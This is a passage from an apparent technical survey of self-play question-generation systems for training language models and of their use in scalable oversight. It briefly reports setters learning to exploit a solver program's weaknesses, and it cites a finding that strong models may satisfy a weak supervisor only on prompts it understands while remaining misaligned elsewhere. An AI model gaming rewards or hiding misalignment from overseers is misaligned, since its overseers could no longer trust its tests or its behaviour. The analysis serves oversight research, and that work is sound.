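If the solver got one of the 64 real problems right before the inner loop and two afterwards, the reward is about 0.016. Chance could easily produce a change of this size, so SOAR averages the results of four copies of the solver for each set of questions. It normally discards the copies, but when the average reward over the last three steps exceeds 0.01, one of the improved copies becomes the new solver, and SOAR saves the questions that copy trained on.

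The setter never sees the real problems. In early experiments, setters that saw sample questions often just copied them.

Sundaram and colleagues tested the saved questions by training a new copy of the original model on them and the real training problems. The table shows how many test problems each model solved at least once in 32 attempts.

| Training | MATH | HARP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5% | 6.4% |
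| Real hard problems only | 9.6% | 8.2% |
| With questions from a setter rewarded for difficulty | 14.1% | 9.6% |
| With SOAR's questions | 18.9% | 12.3% |
| With 128 human-written MATH questions | 21.8% | 11.9% |

The untrained model solves some of these problems because a new set of attempts can succeed where the original 128 failed. Training with SOAR's questions raised the single-attempt success rate from 0.5% to 1.7% on MATH and from 0.4% to 0.7% on HARP, compared with training on the hard problems alone. The questions also helped on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems not used in SOAR's training.

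Sampling four times as many answers during training on the MATH problems alone raised the 32-attempt score only to 12.4%, so more attempts at the hard problems don't fully explain SOAR's lead. That comparison probably still used less computing time than SOAR, which needed 32 GPUs for at least two days per run.

Rewarding difficulty was less reliable. Sundaram and colleagues trained three setters this way, and the questions from one of them led to little or no progress on any of the three collections. Untrained setters sometimes wrote question sets that worked as well as SOAR's, so they could already write useful questions, and training made them do so more consistently.

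The trained setter was no better than the original model at solving the hard MATH problems itself. This is encouraging for oversight, since it suggests that a model can write helpful questions about problems it cannot solve. But SOAR needs the correct answers to the real problems to calculate the setter's reward, so an overseer could not use it as it stands on problems that nobody has solved.

### How many of the keys were wrong

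Sundaram and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge the generated questions and their answer keys. They also estimated how many distinct ideas a set of 128 questions contained. In the table, a key counts as correct only if its question is well posed.

| How the setter was trained | Well posed | Correct key | Distinct ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not trained | 53.6% | 23.2% | 34.9 |
| Rewarded for difficulty | 63.5% | 55.5% | 10.8 |
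| SOAR (saved questions) | 64.6% | 32.8% | 28.3 |

About two thirds of SOAR's saved questions had no correct answer key. Roughly half of these were ill posed. One asks for $x$ in $x^3 - y^3 = (2x+3y)y^2$, a single equation with two unknowns, and gives 3 as the answer. About half of the well-posed questions also had wrong keys.

Sundaram and colleagues conclude that the structure of a question matters more than whether its answer is correct. Their results show that training can still make progress when most answer keys are wrong, but the evidence for structure is weaker. SOAR's questions were well posed about as often as the difficulty-rewarded setter's, so being well posed cannot explain why SOAR's worked better. The difference in variety is much larger and is a more likely cause. SOAR's questions were well posed more often than the untrained setter's, but their answer keys were also correct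 more often, so this comparison does not separate the effect of structure from that of correctness.

A direct test would be to correct the answer keys for SOAR's questions and train another solver on the same set. If that solver did no better than the original, that would show that correct keys matter little at this stage.

### Why wrong keys can still teach

A wrong answer key has no effect on training if the solver never gives that same wrong answer, because all the sampled answers then score the same. Suppose 33 of 100 keys are correct, and the solver matches the correct keys in half of its attempts and the wrong ones in 2%. With eight attempts per question, about 132 correct answers and 11 wrong ones earn the reward. Over 90% of the rewarded answers are then correct, although only a third of the keys are.

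A solution that matches an incorrect answer key can still contain useful reasoning. Claude classified a quarter of SOAR's saved questions as having sound logic but an error in the final calculation. If a solver makes the same error after several correct steps, training rewards both the correct steps and the error.

The solver in SOAR also received a small reward for putting its answer in the required format, even if the answer was wrong. It could therefore learn something from any question, but this is unlikely to explain SOAR's lead, because the solvers trained only on the real problems received the same format reward.

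Wrong majority-vote keys are more harmful. In R-Zero, a wrong key is the solver's most frequent answer, and the filter keeps a question only if at least three of the ten sampled answers match the key. Training on that question therefore rewards a mistake the solver already makes often. This may be why SOAR made progress with a smaller share of correct keys than R-Zero had.

None of this helps with testing, because a question whose answer key the solver never matches drops out of training but counts as a failure in a test. Even a perfect solver would score only about 33% against SOAR's keys. The questions that helped a model learn would need validation and new answer keys before anyone could use them to test it.

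### Open-ended tasks and trained judges

Majority voting needs answers that can match, which good essays rarely do. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) uses a model judge to extend self-play to open-ended tasks such as writing and giving advice. The judge scores each of the solver's responses between 0 and 1, and the solver trains to raise this score. The setter's reward is 1 minus the solver's average score, with a repetition penalty like R-Zero's.

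Like other rewards for the solver's failures, this one encourages confusing tasks. J-Zero trains the solver only on the tasks whose responses have the most varied scores, which should exclude many tasks on which every response scores badly.

A fixed judge also limits how far the solver can improve. Once the judge can no longer tell the solver's better responses from its worse ones, its scores stop being useful. J-Zero therefore trains the judge as well, on pairs of responses to the same task. It decides which response should win from how each was produced, without using the judge's own scores:

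- The solver's response should beat the setter's, because only the solver has trained to answer tasks.
- A response assembled from answers to subtasks should beat one that the solver wrote in one go. This borrows the idea of iterated amplification.

Chu and colleagues checked these assumptions by having Claude Opus 4.8 compare the responses. Leaving out ties, Claude preferred the solver's response to the setter's in 87.9% of pairs at first and in about 66% later. It preferred the assembled response in 21.1% of pairs in the first round, so nearly four fifths of those training labels were apparently wrong. The assembled responses first won more than half of the comparisons in the fourth round, and later won 70% to 80%.

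The method still worked on the whole. Qwen3-4B-Base's average on three open-ended tests rose from 9.6 to 20.8 over ten rounds, compared with 16.4 when the judge stayed fixed. Its average on tests with definite answers rose from 44.9 to 54.4, compared with 52.7 with a fixed judge. Leaving out the assembled responses lowered both averages, so they helped overall despite their poor start.

Automatic judges score the open-ended tests, so some of the improvement may come from learning to produce answers that such judges score highly. This cannot explain the better scores in mathematics. Chu and colleagues also used test scores to choose each method's best checkpoint, which probably makes all the results somewhat better than they would be on new tests.

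J-Zero starts from "zero data" according to its title, but its judge is an existing reward model that was already trained on preference data to score responses, so the system begins with outside information about what a good response looks like. It also took a strong independent model to find that many of the judge's early training labels were wrong. An overseer of the strongest available model would have no such model to check the labels with.

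G-Zero, another system from 2026, does not use a judge. According to Chu and colleagues, the setter writes hints, G-Zero uses them to build pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and the solver learns directly from those pairs. In their comparison, G-Zero raised the four-billion-parameter model's open-ended average only from 9.6 to 10.9, while R-Zero reached 12.7 even though it was designed for mathematics. Chu and colleagues developed a competing method, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

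### New ability or better use of old ability

Scores can rise after self-play because a model has learned to solve new problems, or because it more reliably finds solutions it could already produce. R-Zero's method seems better suited to the second. Its answer key is always an answer the solver already gives, so training on a question can make that answer more frequent but cannot introduce a better one. The training could still help the solver with other questions. R-Zero's tests cannot distinguish the two explanations, because they measure how often a typical attempt succeeds, which rises in either case.

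One way to check how much a model learns from answer keys is to train it with random rewards, which are unrelated to whether its answers are correct. If it improves as much as it does with real answer keys, it has learned little mathematics from the keys. Huang and colleagues mention random rewards among the signals researchers have tried for training without labels, but do not include this control in their own experiments.

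Training the same four-billion-parameter model on human-labelled mathematics problems gave an average of about 50.6% on the seven tests, less than a point above R-Zero's 49.9%. Replacing human labels with answer keys that were often wrong therefore lowered the average only slightly. This would make sense if most of the improvement in both cases came from drawing out ability the model already had. But labels were still useful, because training on them after R-Zero scored 2.35 points higher than training on them alone.

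The improvement also depended on the base model. R-Zero added 7.4 points for Qwen3-4B-Base, but only 2.7 and 2.1 points for two OctoThinker models, which descend from Llama 3.1. Differences like this would make sense if self-play mainly draws out what a model learned in earlier training, though some models may also learn better from this method.

SOAR is a stronger candidate for new ability because it starts with problems that the model had failed 128 times. Sundaram and colleagues argue that it extends what the model can learn beyond the reach of direct training. Their results on MATH leave room for doubt, however:

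| Attempts per problem | Untrained model | After training with SOAR's questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.7% |
| 8 | 2.0% | 8.5% |
| 16 | 3.9% | 13.0% |
| 32 | 7.5% | 18.9% |

The untrained model's score nearly doubles each time the number of attempts doubles. If this continued, its score would reach about 15% with 64 attempts and pass the trained model's 32-attempt score before 128. Growth would probably slow, so these are rough estimates. But the trained model's advantage already shrinks from nearly six times the untrained model's score at one attempt to two and a half times at 32. SOAR may therefore work partly by reducing the number of attempts the model needs to find solutions it could already find.

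Researchers could test whether SOAR gives a model new abilities by letting the trained and untrained models attempt each of the 360 MATH test problems thousands of times. Problems that the trained model solved regularly and the untrained model never solved would be good evidence of new ability. If the untrained model eventually solved nearly all the same problems, SOAR would still have made a weak model more reliable, but it would not have shown that self-play can give a model new abilities.

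## Code, science and professional fields

Shah and colleagues suggested that their method might work in other fields that depend on structured reasoning. Language models can write questions about almost anything, so whether the method would work in a given field depends mostly on where the answer keys come from and whether an overseer would notice a bad question.

### Optimisation problems

Singla and colleagues rewarded setters for writing problems that the optimisation program SCIP needed a long search to solve. When SCIP can't solve a problem at once, it splits it into smaller cases, called nodes. The number of nodes was the main measure of difficulty. The setters wrote three kinds of problem: choosing which warehouses to open, splitting a network in two so that the links cut have the highest total value (max-cut), and packing items into several knapsacks.

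A problem earns no reward unless SCIP can read it and find a workable plan. For a valid problem, most of the reward depends on its hardness,

$$H = 0.25\,g + 0.75\,\min\left(1, \frac{\ln N}{\ln 5000}\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of nodes. The term $g$ measures how far SCIP's early estimate of the best value is from the true one, and reaches its maximum of 1 when they differ by 10%. The rest of the reward is for staying near the requested size and for unusual structure. Without the size term, the setter could raise $N$ just by writing bigger problems.

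Training raised the median for medium-sized max-cut problems from 81 nodes to 364. The estimates were typically off by more than 10% both before and after training, so this increase corresponds to a rise in $H$ from about 0.64 to 0.77.

An overseer can use node counts to compare the difficulty of problems from different stages of training, because SCIP stays the same throughout. Pass rates are less suited to this because they change whenever the solver improves.

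Some problems, however, only look hard. Suppose a warehouse ships 10 units, but the rule requiring it to be open to ship anything is written for up to 1,000 units. SCIP starts with a simplified version of the problem that lets it open a hundredth of this warehouse at a hundredth of the cost. Its early estimate is therefore much too low, even though the real decision is no harder. SCIP can usually fix such estimates by adding further constraints before it starts to search.

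Singla and colleagues also trained one setter with a different program, HiGHS, and a reward that estimated hardness before any repairs. The setter filled its problems with loose rules of this kind. SCIP and a commercial program, Gurobi, solved between a third and more than half of these problems without any search, while HiGHS solved at most 6%. The setter had learned the weaknesses of HiGHS. The main version therefore measures hardness after SCIP's repairs and rejects the worst of these rules.

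The main version's problems were also hard for solvers other than SCIP. The larger trained model still wrote the hardest problems at almost every size when they were solved with HiGHS and Gurobi, which were not used in its training. The share of its warehouse problems that had a workable plan rose by 9 to 19 percentage points. But for the largest max-cut problems, this share fell from 97% to 77%, mostly because the model did not finish writing them. The knapsack problems stayed easy, whichever model wrote them.

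No language model tried to solve these problems. A model without tools might fail on a problem that SCIP solves immediately, and a problem would be about as hard for a model with access to SCIP as it is for SCIP itself. An overseer can therefore learn little from the node count about how difficult a problem is for a language model that reasons in text.

### Programming problems and their tests

In a programming contest, a checker runs each submitted program on a set of tests. Suppose a problem asks for the largest sum of one or more consecutive numbers in a list. For [4, −6, 5, 2], the answer is 7. A common mistake is to start the running best at 0, which gives the wrong answer only when every number is negative, as in [−3, −1]. If the tests include no such list, the faulty program passes.

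*AutoCode* (2025) describes a system in which LLMs write both contest problems and tests, with several rounds of validation. On held-out problems, verdicts from its tests matched the official ones almost 99% of the time, compared with less than 81% for HardTests, an earlier method.

Tests with a 1% overall error rate can still have a serious weakness. If only a tenth of the submitted programs were wrong and every error was a wrong program that passed, the tests would accept one in ten wrong programs. An overseer would need separate error rates for correct and incorrect programs, as with a validator.

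The 99% figure also depends on official verdicts, which a new problem does not have. For these problems, AutoCode produces a reference solution and a brute-force solution, runs both on the tests, and uses disagreements to filter out malformed problems. In the example above, a brute-force solution would add up every possible stretch of the list, which is slow but hard to get wrong.

The two solutions can still be based on the same misreading. If the problem does not specify whether choosing no numbers is allowed, both might allow it and return 0 for [−3, −1]. The solutions would agree, and a solver that reasonably answered −1 would be marked wrong.

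Programmers ranked in the top 0.3% of competitors judged some of AutoCode's new problems good enough for a contest. This result doesn't show how often the system writes problems of that quality.

Human experts are still useful for finding gaps in tests. *AetherCode* (2025), a benchmark of problems from major programming contests, started with automatically generated tests, but these did not reject every wrong program. Sixty-seven competitive programmers then wrote more tests. A smaller team, whose members had each won at least three gold medals in the International Collegiate Programming Contest, audited the tests for every problem. If a model programmed better than any person, its overseer could not count on such experts to spot every gap.

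### Environments written as programs

*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) has one model write whole environments and learn to act in them. An environment is a program that shows the solver a situation, responds to each action and calculates the reward. In a simple example, the solver guesses a hidden five-letter word, and the program gives feedback on each guess and a reward of 1 if the solver finds the word within six tries. The setter writes games like this, or sets of simulated tools with a database and several user requests. For the tool sets, a check on the database shows whether the solver has carried out each request.

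The setter therefore writes the checker as well as the task, which makes the answer key less trustworthy than in Absolute Zero, where Python determines what a program returns. In SPADE, the reward is right only if the code matches the description the solver reads. If a game's description specified the shortest route but its code rewarded any route, the code would run without errors and the solver would learn to ignore distance.

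SPADE discards environments that have syntax errors or do not run, but that check would not catch this fault. Tool environments must also pass a test of every success criterion from several random starting points, and an LLM checks that every criterion has a tool that can meet it.

*Using hints to find solvable tasks*

Liu and colleagues also had the setter write a hint for each environment. The solver plays 16 times with the hint and at least 16 times without it, and part of the setter's reward is the difference in average score:

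$$\text{regret} = \bar r_{\text{with hint}} - \bar r_{\text{without hint}}.$$

In one audio task, for example, the hint raised the average from 0.30 to 0.65, so the regret was 0.35. An environment that nobody can solve has zero regret, because the hint does not help. This gives the setter an incentive to avoid impossible tasks, even though no outside program has the solution.

The setter can also earn regret by giving too much away. Its prompt forbids revealing the exact answer, but Liu and colleagues describe one hint as giving the necessary pattern "almost outright". That hint raised the average from 0 to 1, the largest regret among their examples. For the two smaller models they trained, the hints often misled the solver, and regret was negative for long stretches.

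It is unclear how much the hints contributed. Regret makes up only 40% of the setter's reward, and the other 60% depends mainly on whether the solver wins between 40% and 60% of the time. When Liu and colleagues replaced the whole reward with one that needs no hints, the solver averaged 55.9% on eight tests, compared with 58.3% for SPADE. Because both parts of the reward changed at once, this difference can't be attributed to the hints alone.

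*What the solver gained*

SPADE raised the model's score by about eight points from 50.2%. Training instead on a fixed collection of hand-built environments raised it to 53.0%. Most of SPADE's gain came from tests that resemble its games. Scores on four sets of procedurally generated puzzles rose by an average of 13 points, while scores on contest mathematics, science and coding rose by an average of three. In a separate experiment with tool environments, the score on ACEBench-Agent, a test of tasks that require several tool calls, rose from 62.0% to 75.9%.

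The setter needed outside material to keep its environments varied. The full system gave it freshly chosen documents about mathematics and science. Without them, the solver's best average was 53.5%, and at one point the setter wrote the same rotating-maze game 41 times in a row.

Training on environments written in advance by a stronger model did not work as well. GPT-5.5 wrote a fixed set based on the same kind of documents, and the solver's best average after training on it was 53.0%. Adaptation to the solver may not explain the whole difference, because the setter in SPADE could also see its earlier environments, which GPT-5.5 could not.

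### Questions from a document the solver cannot see

SPADE took the idea of starting from documents from *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier system by some of the same researchers. *SPICE* used 20,000 documents to train a model on questions about mathematics, science and general knowledge. The model acts as the setter, reading a passage and writing a question with its answer, and also as the solver, which sees only the question.

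The hidden passage gives the setter an advantage that it lacks in R-Zero. The setter can use the passage to write a correct answer key for a question that it would get wrong as the solver.

One passage gave the sizes of the Sun and Moon and the distance from Earth to the Sun. Early in training, the setter just asked for the diameter of the Moon. Later, it wrote about an alien moon 3,475 km wide, orbiting at 374,000 km and exactly covering a star as wide as the Sun, 1,391,000 km. The question asks how far away the star is. Objects that look the same size have the same ratio of width to distance, so the answer is

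$$374{,}000 \times \frac{1{,}391{,}000}{3{,}475} \approx 149.7 \text{ million km}.$$

The closest option is 149.6 million km, the distance from Earth to the Sun in the passage.

The later question tests reasoning better, but its answer key is harder to confirm from the passage. The passage gives the distance for Earth, not for the aliens' planet, so the key is correct only because the setter's new numbers fit the old answer. If the setter had put the moon at 300,000 km and kept the same key, the key would have been wrong, because the right answer would have been about 120 million km. The more a setter changes the source material, the more the key depends on the setter's own reasoning.

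*How much the documents helped*

SPICE raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average on 11 tests from 35.8% to 44.9%. R-Zero reached 39.5% and Absolute Zero 40.7% in the same experiments. A version of SPICE without documents, which is a closer comparison, reached 40.7%, against 43.9% with documents in that experiment.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found a smaller advantage in *WIST*, where they rebuilt SPICE from its description because its code was not public. Their version averaged 41.8%, only 1.2 points more than R-Zero. They trained it for 50 steps instead of 640 and used only mathematics documents, so the result may understate how well SPICE can perform.

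WIST gets its documents from the web. A model divides a subject into narrower and narrower topics, such as calculus, then differential equations, then one method for solving them. WIST searches for pages on the narrowest topic, cleans them and trains on questions as SPICE does. It returns more often to topics whose questions the solver gets right about half the time. WIST averaged 43.1%, slightly more than the rebuilt SPICE, and nobody had to assemble a collection of documents for it.

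### When the document is wrong or the question depends on it

SPICE treats a question as valid if it is in the correct format. WIST also filters web pages by address, relevance and repetition, but a relevant page can still be false. The main protection against bad questions is the setter's reward, which for a valid question is

$$r = \exp\left(-\frac{\bigl(p(1-p) - 0.25\bigr)^2}{0.02}\right),$$

where $p$ is the solver's pass rate. The reward is 1 when half the answers match the key and about 0.04 when none or all of them do.

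The setter's reward can reinforce errors that the solver already makes some of the time. Suppose a page contains a false claim and the setter turns it into a question. If the solver never gives the false answer, the setter earns almost nothing, so the reward discourages such questions. But if the claim is a popular misconception that the solver gives as its answer half the time, the setter earns the full reward, and training then makes the solver more likely to repeat the misconception.

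A question can also be impossible to answer without the document, such as one that asks how many patients improved in "the trial" without identifying it. SPICE and WIST prompt the setter to write self-contained questions, but the reward does little to enforce this for multiple-choice questions. A solver that guesses blindly among four options is right a quarter of the time. With eight attempts per question, the setter's average reward is then about 0.68, compared with about 0.91 for the ideal question, which the solver answers correctly half the time. If the solver has to write the answer, blind guesses hardly ever match, so the reward is very small.

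One result from SPICE suggests that most of its questions can be answered without the source document. Liu and colleagues gave questions from the step-200 setter to solvers from later in training, and the pass rate rose from 55% to 85%. If many questions needed the document, the pass rate would not have reached 85% unless the solver had learned the missing facts during training. The result is weaker evidence about questions from later setters. A fixed solver's pass rate on those fell from 55% to 35%, which could mean that the questions became harder, that more answer keys were wrong, or both.

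*A large collection written from documents*

*NATURAL REASONING* (2025) describes 2.8 million questions on subjects including physics, economics and social science. Llama 3.3 70B wrote them from web pages that an LLM had rated highly for reasoning. An LLM then checked whether each question's source page supported a correct answer, and 82% of the questions received a reference answer this way.

Many of these answers are hard to mark automatically. Only 31% of all questions have a reference answer of fewer than ten words. Another 51% have a longer one, often a short summary or a useful clue rather than a full solution.

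Model judges rated these questions more favourably than people did. Three models scored each question from 0 to 10 for being solvable and complete, and 93% of the questions counted as high quality, meaning at least two models gave them 7 or more. Two experts gave 100 of the questions an average score of 6.45, which is below that threshold but still the highest among the datasets they compared. The next best averaged 5.92. The model judges may therefore be more useful for comparing datasets than for deciding how many questions are sound.

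### New questions compared with transfer from mathematics

A model can improve at science because it trained on science questions or because training on mathematics made it better at general reasoning. Only the first explanation requires a question setter that can write science questions. In SPICE, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with different documents, which helps separate these explanations. The scores below are averages over seven mathematics tests and four tests of general reasoning.

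| Documents | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 40.3% | 27.9% |
| Mathematics only | 53.4% | 29.8% |
| General only | 44.4% | 37.0% |
| Both | 50.6% | 35.0% |

Mathematics documents raised the general score by about two points, while general documents raised it by about nine. Writing questions in the new fields therefore helped much more than transfer from mathematics did.

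Some of the nine points may come from practice with multiple-choice questions, which make up most of the general tests. When SPICE wrote only multiple-choice questions, the general score was 35.7%, compared with 31.8% when it wrote none.

*NATURAL REASONING* found a similar pattern when training Llama 3.1 8B to imitate solutions by larger models. Increasing the number of examples from OpenMathInstruct-2, a collection of generated mathematics problems, from 500,000 to 2.8 million raised the score on MATH from 50.8% to 59.3%, but the score on MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects, stayed at about 32%. The same number of questions from the broader collection gave 55.6% on MATH and 46.7% on MMLU-Pro. Different models wrote the solutions for the two collections, so the choice of subjects may not explain the whole gap.

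Transfer can be larger than this. Training on generated integrals raised one small model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions written by human experts, by about five points. Training on SPADE's games raised a larger model's score by a similar amount. Such gains are useful for training, but they do not give an overseer new science questions to test a model with.

WIST provides direct evidence from physics, where Qwen3-4B-Base's score on PhyBench rose from 4.7 to 10.0 out of 100 after 50 steps of training on questions from physics web pages. PhyBench gives partial credit for formulas that resemble the right one, so the model was still far from solving most of the problems.

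### Medicine and law

Li and colleagues also used WIST to train models on medicine. The table shows average scores on three sets of human-written medical questions, two of them from real examinations. SPICE used a collection of medical papers here, while R-Zero used no documents.

| Model | Untrained | R-Zero | SPICE | WIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.9% | 35.9% | 36.5% | 36.7% |
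| Qwen3-8B-Base | 40.2% | 45.1% | 53.1% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 49.1% | 53.3% | 56.3% | 59.1% |

The two larger models gained six to ten points more with WIST than with R-Zero, so they probably learned something specific to medicine from questions about medical documents. The smallest model gained almost nothing from any method. The figures come from each model's best checkpoint, so the gains are somewhat larger than they would be on new tests.

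These results show that generated medical questions can be useful for training. The models took tests written by people, so the results do not show whether the generated questions would be acceptable in an examination. SOAR's questions helped a model learn mathematics even though about two thirds had no correct answer key, so a training gain is weak evidence that a set of questions is sound.

Medical answer keys can also depend on which guidelines apply. American guidelines classify a patient whose blood pressure is consistently 134/84 as having hypertension, while European guidelines set the threshold at 140/90. A setter that reads only an American document could write a question whose answer is clear from the text but forget to specify the American guidelines. Legal questions can have the same problem, since the deadline for suing over a simple breach of contract is generally six years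 in England but five in Scotland. A validator that only looks for contradictions would miss that the guidelines or jurisdiction had been left out, and a program that compares answers would mark a solver wrong for correctly applying the other rule.

Li and colleagues warn that reliable checkers are hard to design for law and medicine, because experts often have to judge the answers and several may be acceptable. Multiple-choice questions avoid part of this problem, but someone still has to confirm that the answer marked correct is better than every other option.

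A proper test of generated examination questions would have several doctors or lawyers review them without knowing who wrote them, and would report how many had a wrong answer key, a second correct option or a missing detail. Real candidates could then answer the questions alongside human-written ones, to compare how difficult they are and how well they separate stronger candidates from weaker ones. A model's approval could not replace the expert review, as the teachers' reviews of Vietnamese mathematics questions showed. Questions that separate students well might not separate strong language models, which may know every fact in the syllabus and fail for different reasons.

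### Checkers and evidence by field

The table covers evidence about the questions themselves as well as training gains.

| Field | Checker | Strength of evidence | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation | Program that can prove the best value | Strong for validity and for difficulty to other programs; none for difficulty to language models | Problems that only look hard |
| Programming problems | Tests run on the submitted program | Strong for tests of existing problems; limited for new problems | Missing tests and shared misreadings |
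| Executable environments | Code written by the setter | Moderate for training; weak for whether the code rewards the right thing | Rewards that do not match the task |
| Science and general knowledge | Comparison with a key based on a document | Moderate for training; weak for the accuracy of the keys | False documents and missing context |
| Medicine | Comparison with a key, with experts needed to confirm it | Moderate for training larger models; weak for use in examinations | Keys that depend on unstated guidelines |
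| Law | Experts in most cases | Very weak, with no separate result for law in these experiments | Keys that depend on place and date |

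## Whether a weaker overseer's questions work on a stronger model

VHG, the system that rewards its setter only for questions a validator accepts, comes closest to testing strong models with a weaker model's questions. Its setter and solver both started from Qwen3-4B-Base, which has four billion parameters. According to *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning*, its developers collected questions that this solver never answered correctly and gave them to three larger models from the same family:

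| Solver | Integrals, single attempt | Integrals, best of eight | General mathematics, single attempt | General mathematics, best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 39.5% | 79.0% | 34.5% | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 49.2% | 85.5% | 41.5% | 67.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 47.0% | 86.0% | 41.3% | 70.7% |

All three models failed more than half of their attempts, so a small model can write questions that are hard for a model eight times its size. The integrals varied in difficulty, though. If the largest model had a 47% chance of solving each integral each time, it would solve over 99% of them within eight attempts. It solved 86%, so the set includes some integrals that it usually solves and others that it almost never solves.

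The integrals are the more useful evidence for oversight because an algebra program confirmed their answer keys. The 14% that the largest model left unsolved are therefore almost certainly sound. The same model left 29% of the general mathematics questions unsolved, but only a model judge had approved those questions. Some of the 29% may have wrong answer keys, since selecting hard questions also brings in faulty ones.

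In general mathematics, VHG's overseer was not really weak either, since its model judges were presumably stronger than any of the three solvers. The setter also had help, because it first learned to write questions from examples by a DeepSeek chat model.

The largest model, Qwen3-32B, also did no better than the next largest, Qwen3-14B, on single attempts at either set of questions. The two may be about equally good at such problems, or the questions may not test what the larger model does better.

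VHG's developers suggest that stronger models could benefit from training on a weaker model's questions, but they trained only the four-billion-parameter solver. Their results also don't cover the larger models' other work.

### A test with experts at the end

Researchers use the name sandwiching for the design that Bowman and colleagues describe, in which non-experts supervise a model and experts only grade the outcome. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, specify that the model outperforms unassisted people but not experts. Bowman and colleagues used the design to study people who simply talked to a model. An experiment with generated questions could work like this:

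1. The strong model completes a set of tasks, and experts grade its answers. The non-experts do not see these grades.
2. The non-experts write questions on related topics with the help of a weaker model, and settle the answer keys without consulting the experts.
3. The strong model answers these questions, and a checker scores it.
4. The non-experts use the scores to decide which of the model's original answers to trust.
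5. The researchers compare these decisions with the experts' grades.

Even accurate scores might not change which answers the non-experts accept. Suppose half of the original tasks are algebra and half are geometry, and each task has two possible answers. The model is right on 95% of the algebra tasks and 55% of the geometry tasks. If the non-experts learn exactly these rates from the generated questions, they should still accept the model's answer every time unless they have other evidence, so their accuracy stays at 75%.

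The scores become useful if the non-experts can send some answers to an expert. If the expert corrects a random half of the answers, 87.5% end up right, compared with 97.5% if the expert corrects all the geometry answers instead. A good experiment would therefore give the non-experts limited expert time and measure how well they use it. It would also include a group that talks freely with the model for as long as the others spend writing questions, since the questions are only worthwhile if they work better than a conversation.

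Shah and colleagues did not run such an experiment, and the VHG, R-Zero and SOAR papers do not include one. Their results do not show whether scores on generated questions would help the non-experts choose.

### Labels, critiques and the size of the gap

Research on other kinds of weak supervision gives some idea of what to expect. Burns and colleagues (2023) studied weak-to-strong generalization, asking whether a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels could outperform the weaker model. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites later analyses in which the gain is limited by how far the strong model departs from those labels. For example, if 80% of the labels are right and the strong model disagrees with 10% of them, it can be right at most 90% of the time.

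The student reaches that limit only if every disagreement corrects an error. This is more likely when the teacher's errors look random, because the student can learn the general rule without learning the errors, whereas a consistent error looks like part of the rule.

Jin and colleagues also mention a finding by other researchers that strong models can satisfy a weak supervisor on prompts it understands, yet remain misaligned on prompts it does not. This is a serious problem for generated tests, because an overseer that can only write questions it understands may never see the misaligned behaviour.

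*Critiques instead of labels*

Jin and colleagues suggest that a weak model should criticise a strong model's answers instead of labelling them. A critic can point out that a boundary case needs checking without knowing what the check will show. In their experiments, the strong model answered a question, the weak model criticised the answer, and the strong model revised it. The table gives the share of problems that the strong model, Phi-4, solved at least once in 16 attempts. Phi-4 has 14 billion parameters, and its critic had 3.8 billion. GPQA Diamond contains difficult science questions, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions exactly.

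| Method | GPQA Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| No revision | 83.8% | 77.8% |
| Revision after a critique of the same answer | 90.4% | 90.8% |
| Revision after a random critique of any of the 16 answers | 87.4% | 88.5% |
| Revision after a critique that had spoiled a right answer, if there was one | 83.3% | 88.0% |

On the science questions, the gain depended on the quality of the critique, and harmful critiques eliminated it. On IFEval, most of the gain remained even with harmful critiques, so Phi-4 may have improved mainly because it had a second chance to answer. Having the strong model revise without a critique would have measured this effect, but Jin and colleagues did not include that version.

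The weak critic also seemed to help a model that reasons at length. Qwen3-8B solved 45 of 60 competition problems on the first attempt with critiques from a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 43 without them, a difference that could easily be chance.

Jin and colleagues trained strong models to answer as they would after seeing a useful critique. On 121 held-out science questions, the average score of a four-billion-parameter model rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the end of training. Jin and colleagues present critiques as a more practical kind of weak supervision than labels, but they did not train a model on weak labels for comparison.

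They also kept a critique for training only if the revised answer was correct, so they needed the correct answers. An overseer usually lacks these for the work it wants to supervise, but could get them for generated questions by building each question from its answer. It could then train the strong model on the critiques that led to correct answers on those questions, and test whether the improvement carries over to the work it wants to supervise.

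*What happens as the gap grows*

In their study of confirmation bias, Recchia and colleagues cite work by Engels and colleagues (2025) on how oversight performance changes with model performance. They also describe an earlier experiment in which a single model argued for an assigned answer, whether right or wrong. Stronger models persuaded the judges more often, so the judges became less accurate. By contrast, *FindTheFlaws* cites two studies in which two models argued for opposite answers and judges became more accurate as the models got stronger.

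A stronger model does not have to make oversight worse if some of its added ability helps the judge. A weak setter that writes the test alone gets no such help, so its questions will probably become too easy as the solver improves. A setter as strong as the solver could keep the questions hard enough, but the overseer would then need a way to check questions and answer keys from a model it cannot judge.

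### When the setter, validator and solver make the same mistake

Suppose a setter, a validator and a solver each get 10% of questions wrong. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong on only 0.1% of questions. But if half of each model's errors come from misconceptions all three share, all three are wrong on about 5%. On those questions, the setter writes a wrong answer key, the validator approves it, and the solver gets credit for giving the same wrong answer.

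As with other wrong answer keys, a better solver without the misconceptions would score lower, and training would push it towards the misconceptions. This risk has some experimental support, since wrong keys were the largest cause of models' advantage on their own tests in the *Silencer* experiments.

People can share a model's blind spots too. In *FindTheFlaws*, the published version of the 2025 paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested models and programmers on arguments that reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. For example, an argument might correctly call a program faulty but blame its speed, when the real fault is that it skips the last item in a list. The best model identified the argument's flaw in 40% of cases, compared with a human baseline of 26%. Models and annotators both often missed subtle errors of this kind. But the experts agreed with each other so rarely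 that some apparent misses may be different descriptions of the same problem.

The best remedy is to give at least one of the three roles to something that does not learn from the same text. VHG's algebra program differentiates an answer without relying on what any model has learned about integrals. A proof assistant offers similar protection.

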